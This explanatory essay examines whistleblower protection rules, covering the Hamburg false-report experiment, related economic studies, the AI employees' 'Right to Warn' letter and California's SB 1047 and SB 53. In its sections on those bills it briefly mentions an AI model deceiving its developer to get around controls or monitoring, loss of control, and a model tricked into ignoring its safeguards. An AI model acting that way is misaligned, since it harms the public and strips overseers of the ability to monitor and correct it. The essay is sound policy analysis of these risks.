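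Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, collected evidence that people take this risk seriously. Anechiarico and Jacobs wrote in a 1996 study of New York City's administration that some poor performers file claims "to keep their jobs as long as possible". Lawyers made a similar claim about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to *USA Today* in 2004. OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. These dismissals don't show that the original reports were false, because OSHA was ruling on complaints of retaliation. An employee whose report was true can still lose such a case for lack of proof about the employer's motive.

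In a laboratory, experimenters know how much misconduct goes unreported and how many reports are lies. Nobody knows either for real companies, so company records can't settle whether loose or strict protection works better.

### The Hamburg experiment

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game for money. In each of 30 rounds they formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. A round went as follows:

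1. The employer chose "circle" or "triangle". Triangle earned the employer 50 points but harmed the third party and broke a fictitious law.
2. The employee decided whether to ask for an investigation if the employer chose triangle, and whether to ask for one if the employer chose circle.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
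4. The employer decided whether to dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40.

About half the employees were weak workers, who produced 30 points for the employer, and the rest were strong workers, who produced 80. A replacement produced 70. Employers therefore had a financial reason to dismiss every weak worker and keep every strong one, and weak workers had a reason to file a false report if it would save their job.

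In the model behind the experiment, prosecutors investigate whenever they receive a report and never otherwise. Employees dislike leaving misconduct undetected, and some employers dislike keeping a whistleblower. Without protection, a weak worker expects to be dismissed anyway, so loses nothing by reporting real misconduct, while a strong worker must weigh conscience against the risk of dismissal. If anyone who reports is protected, both types report all misconduct, but weak workers also accuse innocent employers. The model predicts less misconduct overall, because employers with strong workers can no longer count on them to stay silent.

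The experimenters compared four main rules. The first gave nobody protection, and under the second, an employee who made any report could not be dismissed. The third protected the employee only if the prosecutor had investigated, and the fourth only if the investigation had found misconduct. An earlier version of the study, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), called the second and third rules "belief-based" and the fourth "fact-based".

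| | No protection | Any report | Report and investigation | Misconduct found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak workers who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Strong workers who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Weak workers who accused an innocent employer | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| Strong workers who accused an innocent employer | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
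| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Misconduct by employers with weak workers | 38% | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Misconduct by employers with strong workers | 42% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

Employees had good reason to fear retaliation. When workers had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the strong workers who reported them and only 1% of those who kept quiet, although they lost 10 points for each strong worker they dismissed.

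Protecting every report greatly increased true reports and increased false ones even more. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate, so the share of misconduct that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%. Misconduct did not fall. Among employers with strong workers, it appeared to rise from 42% to 56%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The fourth rule kept most of the gain in true reports and nearly eliminated false ones by strong workers. Prosecutors missed misconduct or investigated an innocent employer in 23% of cases, compared with 31% without protection and 41% when any report was enough for protection. It is less clear whether the fourth rule reduced misconduct compared with no protection. Among employers with weak workers, misconduct fell from 38% to 20%, a drop that is statistically significant in the 2020 analysis but not in the 2017 one.

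The results also depended on the job market. In two further versions of the game, a replacement was no more productive than a weak worker, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Protecting every report in these versions raised the share of misconduct that workers reported from about half to more than 90%, and it reduced misconduct by employers with weak workers from 50% to 32%. False reports rose again, from about 5% to 61% among weak workers and 48% among strong ones.

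### Why prosecutors held back

The prosecutors were cautious partly because of the scoring. Compared with doing nothing, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. A prosecutor who cared only about their own score should have investigated only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71% were true, just enough to justify investigating, but the share fell to 58% when any report brought protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues calculated in 2017 that investigating was still worthwhile at 58% for a prosecutor who gave the third party's losses at least 22% as much weight as their own.

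But false reports can't be the whole explanation. Prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both the third and fourth rules, although the share of true reports was 54% under one and 76% under the other. The fourth rule also produced more reliable reports than no protection did, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how reliable reports are once they know that whistleblowers have protection, even when few whistleblowers are lying. If so, officials might catch more misconduct by learning how reliable the reports are, without changing the trigger.

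Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider drew different lessons from these results in the two versions of their study. In 2017 they blamed false claims for prosecutors' caution and concluded that fact-based rules work better. In 2020 they wrote that the fourth rule was "not meant as a policy recommendation", because it leaves out too much of real life. In the game, for instance, an investigation confirms a true report at once. In Germany, by contrast, several courts refused to reverse the dismissal of Heinisch, a geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer, before the European Court of Human Rights upheld her protection.

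In one test in the 2017 version, investigators missed real misconduct 30% of the time. Employees still reported most of it, but misconduct rose to 32% among employers with weak workers and 65% among those with strong ones. Misconduct was then no longer significantly lower than when any report brought protection.

### What "fact-based" meant

The fourth rule required an investigation to find that the employer had broken the rules, but it did not require an injury. It therefore most resembles the actual-violation rule that New York abandoned in 2022. It was stricter in that an employee had no protection if the prosecutor ignored a true report.

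The experiment also could not have tested a rule that protects reports only after harm has happened. Triangle always hurt the third party, who lost 50 points even if the prosecutor caught the employer and 70 if not. No round included a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, so the results can't show what happens when a law doesn't protect warnings of such dangers.

Employees also knew for certain what their employer had done, so they didn't have to make forecasts or rely on incomplete evidence, and they couldn't make an honest mistake about the facts. Under these conditions, a fact-based rule puts honest employees at little risk because they already know what an investigation will find. Frank Bordell, the health physicist in New York, had only a preliminary estimate of his colleagues' radiation exposure, so a rule that deters liars in Hamburg would also deter someone like him.

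The loose rule in the experiment was looser than most real ones because it protected every report, whatever the grounds. A court applying a reasonable-belief test can reject a baseless report. Mechtenberg and colleagues reply that a judge may struggle to tell a reasonable claim from an invented one when both depend on complicated inside information. They also accept that real employees would probably lie less often than the students in the experiment did, because a false accusation can damage a career.

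The experiment does support requiring evidence, which an employee can often provide before anyone is hurt, as the engineer with the pathogen results could. A rule that protected reports only after harm had happened would exclude the engineer's report, but after an attack it could cover a much weaker one by someone who had never seen the test.

The argument for strictness is harder to answer when a report contains little besides a forecast, such as a warning that future systems will escape human control. A law could still require the employee to explain the reasoning and identify present facts that support it, but a court would struggle to judge whether the belief was reasonable.

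### Learning from reports that nobody can verify

Prosecutors in Hamburg could always discover the truth by paying for an investigation. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a harder problem, in which an authority must rely on reports it can't verify and the accused can threaten to punish the whistleblower.

In their model, the accused sees only whether the authority intervenes, not the report itself. An authority whose interventions follow reports too closely therefore exposes its informants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 20% chance that its employee has complained. If the authority inspects 90% of companies after a complaint and 10% of the others, an inspection raises that chance to 69%. The company can then threaten to punish the employee after any inspection, and the employee it punishes will usually have complained.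 If the authority instead inspects 60% after a complaint and 30% without one, an inspection raises the chance to only 33%. Inspecting some companies that nobody has complained about therefore helps protect employees who do complain.

The authority can also learn from the total number of complaints. It might first inspect 20% of companies with a complaint and 10% of those without, then raise the rates to 80% and 40%. Because the ratio is still two to one, an inspection reveals no more about who complained than before. In the model, any change in the number of complaints must come from a change in the companies' conduct, so the size of the change gives a minimum estimate of the initial misconduct. This works even if some employees complain out of malice.

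The model weakens the claim that a report is useless unless somebody can prove it. But it covers ongoing misconduct that companies can stop, not accidents that might happen. The method also needs many complaints, which may be hard to get when only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) gives a less hopeful result in a related model, in which one person has several potential victims. If the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, each victim wants to report only when others are likely to, so an accusation partly reflects a guess about whether others will accuse. Reports can then become almost uninformative, and crime can become common. One of the paper's remedies is a lighter punishment, which suggests that the reliability of reports depends on their consequences as well as on who has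 protection.

### When losing a job costs less

Outside the laboratory, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied how substantial increases in US unemployment benefits affected whistleblowing. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly, so employees have less to fear from reporting their employer.

Employees did file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties also rose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found these effects mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring. In an earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, they estimated that a law preventing all job losses among whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%. They also ruled out that higher benefits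 had caused more misconduct, and concluded that the additional complaints had merit.

The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not all false. But the study does not directly test whether protection encourages false complaints. An employee can collect unemployment benefits without complaining, so an underperforming worker gains nothing by inventing a complaint. Under a whistleblower law, a false complaint might save that worker's job. The 36.9% estimate is therefore better read as a measure of how much fear silences people than as a forecast of any particular statute's effect.

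Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* that injuries fell substantially in states whose courts adopted the public-policy exception to employment at will, and that the exception explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The exception also protects workers who claim compensation after an injury, so early warnings can't account for all of the improvement. In a working paper on the same research, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) reported that whistleblower statutes improved safety only if employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them, so even a well-chosen trigger for protection may achieve little if the penalties for retaliation are weak.

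Economists have also studied cash rewards, which might seem even more likely than job protection to attract false claims. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined court decisions that increased rewards under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. People filed more lawsuits after these decisions, and the government joined a larger percentage of them, so the extra suits do not seem to have been mostly worthless. However, the act pays only when the government recovers money, whereas a protected employee can keep their job even if the report turns out to be wrong.

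### A hundred warnings

None of these studies measured warnings of rare disasters, where missing a true report would do much more harm than in the Hamburg game. An example with invented figures shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose employees at AI companies send a regulator 100 warnings in a year, and five are true. Each inquiry costs $1 million, and acting on a true warning saves $500 million on average. Examining all 100 would cost $100 million and save $2.5 billion. Inquiries save more than they cost as long as more than one warning in 500 is true, whereas a self-interested prosecutor in Hamburg needed more than two in three to be true.

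Now suppose the regulator has enough staff for only 20 inquiries. If it chooses at random, it will find one true warning on average. It could instead first set aside warnings that offer no evidence anyone else could check. If that leaves 30 warnings, three of them true, 20 inquiries will find two true warnings on average. The screen doubles the benefit, from $500 million to $1 billion, but it sets aside two true warnings. A regulator with more staff should examine the 30 first and then the rest.

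Loose protection might also attract another 400 warnings, all false. Examining all 500 would cost $500 million and still be worthwhile, but the 20 random inquiries would now find a true warning only once every five years on average. If each inquiry also cost the company $10 million by delaying a product, it would be worthwhile only when more than about one warning in 45 was true. The original 100 would still be worth examining, but the 500 would not. The fear of false reports is therefore most justified when there are few inspectors or when inquiries disrupt the business.

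The regulator can screen warnings in this way without removing protection from the employees who sent them. A legislature can also make protection depend on evidence, as the federal danger standard does by requiring a "substantial and specific" danger. That would probably discourage some false warnings and also silence some employees who are right but unsure whether their evidence is good enough.

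A realised-harm trigger protects employees only after harm has happened, however strong their evidence. Before the first disaster, it protects none of the 100 employees, including the five whose warnings are true.

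## 2024 to mid-2025: AI employees ask for a right to warn

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad contracts or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the contracts would essentially have barred former staff indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even over facts already public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign although he expected to lose his equity.

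OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But any AI company could offer its staff a similar contract, and it was unclear whether a court would uphold one against a genuine whistleblower. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose. A ban on dismissal would not have helped, since the people signing were already leaving.

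### Why existing law was little use

California's general whistleblower law was the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but it covers only reports of suspected legal violations, and few laws governed AI development in 2024. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offered little more, according to Broad-Cavanagh in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*. It did not cover OpenAI, a private company. Even at a public company, an employee worried about a dangerous model would generally have needed to point to fraud, such as misleading investors about the model's safety.

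Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks once someone tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and carries on. If a disaster followed, an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits, but until then an employee can't be confident that the company has done anything illegal. So in an industry with few rules, a law that protects only reports of violations can work much like one that protects employees only after harm has occurred.

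One answer is to write more rules. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with other rules". The EU Directive also helps AI employees this way, by protecting reports of breaches of the AI Act. But rules can take years to catch up with a technology. Bullock and Arnold cite the file-sharing service Napster, founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not resolve their legal status until 2005.

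### The open letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed by name, while six others signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew a lot about the dangers of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared "are not yet regulated".

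They asked the companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
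4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth was the most contentious, because it could mean publishing a company's secrets. The signatories accepted that once an anonymous process like the one they described existed, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

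A legislature would have struggled to enact these requests as written. The letter's examples of risk ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, but it set no minimum size or likelihood of harm and did not require the employee's belief to be reasonable. Compliance was also voluntary, so employees gained little if their company refused the requests or agreed to them and then broke its word.

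### What SB 1047 would have protected

California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them, adopt safety plans and submit to audits. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some large modifications of them.

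In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with three paragraphs from the open letter. But at that stage the bill protected only employees who told the state attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's requirements. Wiener agreed to expand the protection.

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) protected employees who gave information to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe the information indicated either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety requirements or that an AI model posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm". The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

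The bill did not require that anyone had been hurt or that the employer had broken a rule. It also did not require the harm to be probable or near, whereas the federal courts' *Chambers* factors and the British *Kraus* test do, in different ways. The bill left "unreasonable risk" undefined, but a risk can be unreasonable because the possible harm is so large. The engineer who put the chance of an attack at 2% would have had a much better argument under this wording than under *Kraus*.

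The harm did have to be very large. The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
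- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not say how many casualties counted as "mass". The cyberattacks Bullock and Arnold imagined, which would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, might not have met the threshold unless many people were likely to be hurt. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A company about to release a model that helped with pathogens would probably have argued that published papers offered the same help, and the engineer would have needed test results showing that the model provided more help than the papers did.

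SB 1047 would have protected employees whatever their job, so a salesperson who saw the pathogen results could have reported them. It would also have protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers if they were involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 applied that condition only to contractors and advisers, but SB 53 later used nearly the same phrase to restrict which employees can report a danger that breaks no law.

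The danger clause also covered models too small for the bill's other requirements, if their developer had also built a large one. But the definition of critical harm mentioned only harm from covered models and close copies of them, so an employer could have argued that a smaller model could not cause "critical harm" as the bill defined it. A court would probably have rejected that argument, because accepting it would have made the reference to smaller models pointless.

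The bill was narrower about who could receive a report. Its ban on retaliation mentioned only reports to the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner, which excluded journalists and outside researchers. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it and share reports with uninvolved directors every quarter. The channel was for reporting suspected lawbreaking, misleading statements about the safety plan and known risks that the company had hidden from its staff. The bill might not have protected an employee who told only a manager about a danger that was lawful and known to everyone at the company.

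Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 would also have required companies to report incidents that had not yet caused harm. A developer would have had 72 hours to report any incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of important safety controls, that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm.

### What opponents objected to

Anthropic supported much of the bill but made the most detailed criticism of its whistleblower terms. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that the protection was too broad and could encourage "spurious" reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies for reasons barely related to catastrophe. It wanted to protect only reports that a company had failed to follow its safety plan or had made false statements about it.

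Anthropic also wanted to drop every whistleblower requirement that mentioned contractors, because the wording seemed to include "anything from data labelers to food vendors". The final bill still prohibited contractors and subcontractors from retaliating. But to be protected, a food vendor's employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that an AI model threatened mass casualties or comparable harm, and few could have shown that.

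Under Anthropic's proposal, employees could have reported that their company had broken its safety plan before anyone was hurt. Anthropic did argue against "pre-harm enforcement" in the same letter, but the term referred to the state's power to sue companies over the content of their safety plans before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods, and that companies would take more care if they knew they could be liable for a catastrophe.

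The proposal's weakness was that companies would have written the plans themselves. The engineer would have been protected if releasing the pathogen model broke the company's plan, but not if a lax plan allowed it, so employees at the least careful companies would have had the least protection. The Hamburg experiment somewhat supports Anthropic's worry about spurious reports, but SB 1047 required reasonable cause and a feared harm on an enormous scale.

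Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. It still called the whistleblower protections "overly expansive" and "subject to abuse", but thought the burden would be manageable if the state showed restraint.

Most of the other objections were not about whistleblowers. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about an early draft that asked developers to judge whether a model was safe before training it, and about a duty to be able to shut models down. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that federal rules would be better. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom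 Letter SB 1047* (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts.

A letter opposing the bill, posted on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, criticised its focus on "speculative misuse" instead of existing problems such as scams, but said the writers would support the bill's whistleblower provisions. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign the bill.

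Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerned the whistleblower terms, and the danger clause partly met the first by covering smaller models. But the veto ended those terms along with the rest of the bill.

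### What the governor's experts advised

Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state on governing the most capable AI models. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and issued its final report on June 17.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments need not wait for harm before making policy. It pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. It recommended that policymakers use simulations, tests and the history of other industries as well as observed damage. The argument concerned evidence for AI policy in general, but it applies equally well to an employee with worrying test results.

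Bommasani and colleagues gave more tentative advice on whistleblowers. They noted that most existing laws cover employees, and identified whether to protect contractors as a central question for AI. Protecting contractors and other outsiders could make companies more accountable, but it could also cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. They did not say whether accountability or cost should take priority.

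They observed that many existing protections focus on violations of law. A company could create a clear risk by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, yet break no law. For that reason, they wrote, policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", perhaps borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. They also recommended clear reporting procedures, partly to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from spreading.

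The press claim that the report recommended protecting reports of any safety risk is therefore overstated, because "may consider" presents an option and "a broader range" does not mean everything. Bommasani and colleagues also stated at the outset that they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation. Their one example, a company that ignores its own safety policy, would have qualified even under Anthropic's narrow proposal. Their reference to good faith does suggest broader protection, but they did not turn it into a legal test or propose a minimum size of harm.

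They were firmer about a separate system for reporting "adverse events", in which developers would have to report certain harms and users could do so voluntarily. They recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria risk "drowning signal in noise". This advice concerned reports to the government by companies and users, so it doesn't support making employees wait until someone is hurt.

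Other experts had also backed whistleblower protection. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 possible safety measures. For each of four kinds of risk, including risks from biological and other weapons, between 66% and 75% agreed that protecting whistleblowers would effectively reduce it. But the survey asked them to assume that competent regulators would oversee the measures, and only 7.9% of respondents came from industry. It described the measure as safe reporting of "concerns", so the answers don't show whether the experts preferred a danger standard to a rule about violations.

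Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left non-disclosure agreements and enforcement out of their report, though they called both essential considerations. The report so offered no advice on contracts like those OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would prevent companies from using such contracts to waive whistleblowers' rights.

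## 2025: California's SB 53 and the dispute over what it protects

While that federal bill was pending in Congress, Wiener tried again in California. SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's safety requirements with duties to publish plans and report incidents, but it kept the idea that employees of AI companies should be able to report a danger that breaks no law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

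The clause of SB 53 that protects employees does not require injury or death to have happened first, although harm does matter in another part of the law. Critics soon argued, however, that the new law mostly protects employees after the damage is done. In December, San Francisco Public Press wrongly wrote that the problem must already have led to injury or death unless the employee was predicting a catastrophe.

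### Sections 1107 and 1107.1

One part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in the Business and Professions Code, sets out what AI companies must publish and report. Another part, in the Labor Code, protects employees. The two parts define their terms slightly differently.

Both parts apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now.

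Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code contains the protection. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger results from a catastrophic risk.
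- The developer has violated the part of the Act on publishing and reporting.

The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not protect telling a journalist.

Section 1107 defines the terms. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

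1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

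A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things in it:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
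- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The engineer with the pathogen results meets most of these conditions. Managing this kind of risk is the engineer's job, the attorney general is on the list of recipients, and the model gives help with a biological weapon. Nobody has to have been hurt, but the engineer would still need reasonable grounds for thinking that an attack could kill or injure more than 50 people and that the danger is specific and substantial.

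The model doesn't have to be one of the largest, either. The Labor Code part covers any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, as long as its developer has also trained or begun training a frontier model. Wiener told an Assembly committee this on September 11, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The law doesn't cover a start-up that has never begun training a frontier model, even if its product is very dangerous.

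### Where the harm-first reading comes from

SB 53's list of four types of critical safety incident in the Labor Code determines which jobs are covered, not what an employee may disclose. A similar list in the Business and Professions Code determines what companies must report to the state. San Francisco Public Press, however, wrote that the law protects reports of only four types of incident, three of which require that injury or death has already occurred.

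An employee can be responsible for the risk of an incident long before one happens. The newspaper also misdescribed the fourth type of incident, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, as one in which a whistleblower accurately predicts a catastrophe. An employee's prediction doesn't have to be accurate to be protected.

Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, made a similar argument two months earlier in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). She listed the three types that require harm but left out the one about deception, and objected that a concern should not have to end in such "dramatic occurrences" to be worth reporting. Her objections to the size threshold and the narrow range of protected jobs don't depend on this mistake.

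At a press event on November 10, the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who reported a safety concern before harm occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he said, adding that before was obviously better. Critics replied that the law protected reports made before harm only if they concerned catastrophes.

Wiener was right about timing, and the critics were right that the law leaves out many smaller dangers. It excludes them because of their size, whether or not harm has already happened. An employee who reported that a model had killed ten people would not qualify under the danger clause unless there was a material risk that a further incident would kill or injure more than 50.

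Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to be able to prove how much damage the risk would cause. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", which is much less than proof. LawAI considers this test favourable to whistleblowers and thinks it encourages them to speak before a concern turns into concrete harm.

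Rosenberg still has a point, because the employee needs reasonable grounds for every part of the definition, including the scale of the harm and how the model would cause it.

### Where harm still matters

Harm does matter when an employee reports that the company has concealed a critical safety incident, because three of the four types of incident require harm to have occurred.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet used them. The company has no duty to tell the state about the theft, so an employee who reports its silence can't claim that it breached one. If the thieves then use the model to empty bank accounts, the two sets of definitions treat the theft differently. The Labor Code counts loss of property, so the security staff who guard the weights are responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident. The list that governs companies' reports counts only death or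 bodily injury when weights are stolen, so the company still doesn't have to report the theft unless the loss is large enough to be catastrophic.

The employee may have other ways to report the theft. If the stolen model could help somebody build a weapon, the danger clause may apply. A large developer must also follow its own published cybersecurity practices, and the theft might show that it had not.

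LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident. For example, an employee might be covered because their job includes preventing a loss of control that could kill three people. If they warn that this could happen, the warning is not protected unless it also reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of law.

If, however, a model deceptively disables its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it by a deadline. An employee who reasonably believes that the developer missed that deadline can report the failure even if nobody was hurt.

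### Violations that any employee can report

A company can break most of the Act's other rules without harming anyone:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large one also may not mislead people about whether it follows its safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.
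- A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and decisions to release a model.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.
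- A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

If the engineer's company falsely announced that its tests had found no biological risk, the engineer could report it the same day. If the company's framework promised certain safeguards before release and the manager skipped them, the engineer could report that too.

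However, the state does not decide what a developer must promise in its framework, so a lax framework may permit a dangerous release, as could have happened under Anthropic's 2024 proposal. SB 53 partly fixes this by letting covered employees report the danger itself.

Employees who are not covered can also report violations of the Act under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Section 1107.1 states that it does not limit this right. Luskin found the purpose of this provision unclear, but its effect is fairly clear. A salesperson who learns that the company lied about the pathogen tests can tell the attorney general, but one who sees the results and knows of no lie or other violation has no protection under SB 53 for reporting the danger.

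So SB 53 gives all employees roughly what Anthropic had proposed, and gives safety staff something like the danger clause of SB 1047. The newspaper said that only people in narrow safety roles qualify, which is true of the danger clause but not of the whole law.

It is unclear how many people have those roles. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights counts as an incident under the Labor Code if it causes a loss of property. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Employees whose protection depends on which reading is right may not find out until after they are fired.

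Contractors are in the weakest position, although a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, are particularly concerned about outside organisations that evaluate models. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator or even the developer's own board.

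### Forty-nine deaths, or a 1% chance of 10,000

Suppose one covered employee is certain that a runaway model will kill 49 people at a chemical plant, and another sees a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 49 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The warning about the plant does not qualify, however good the evidence, because only 49 people are at risk. The warning about the attack may qualify, because the definition of catastrophic risk sets no minimum probability. It requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material, and the Act defines neither word.

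The second employee must also show reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". This wording is almost the same as the federal standard's, and under the *Chambers* factors a low probability counts against the employee. California's courts don't have to follow those federal decisions but may well look to them. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths could therefore be a catastrophic risk but not a specific enough danger.

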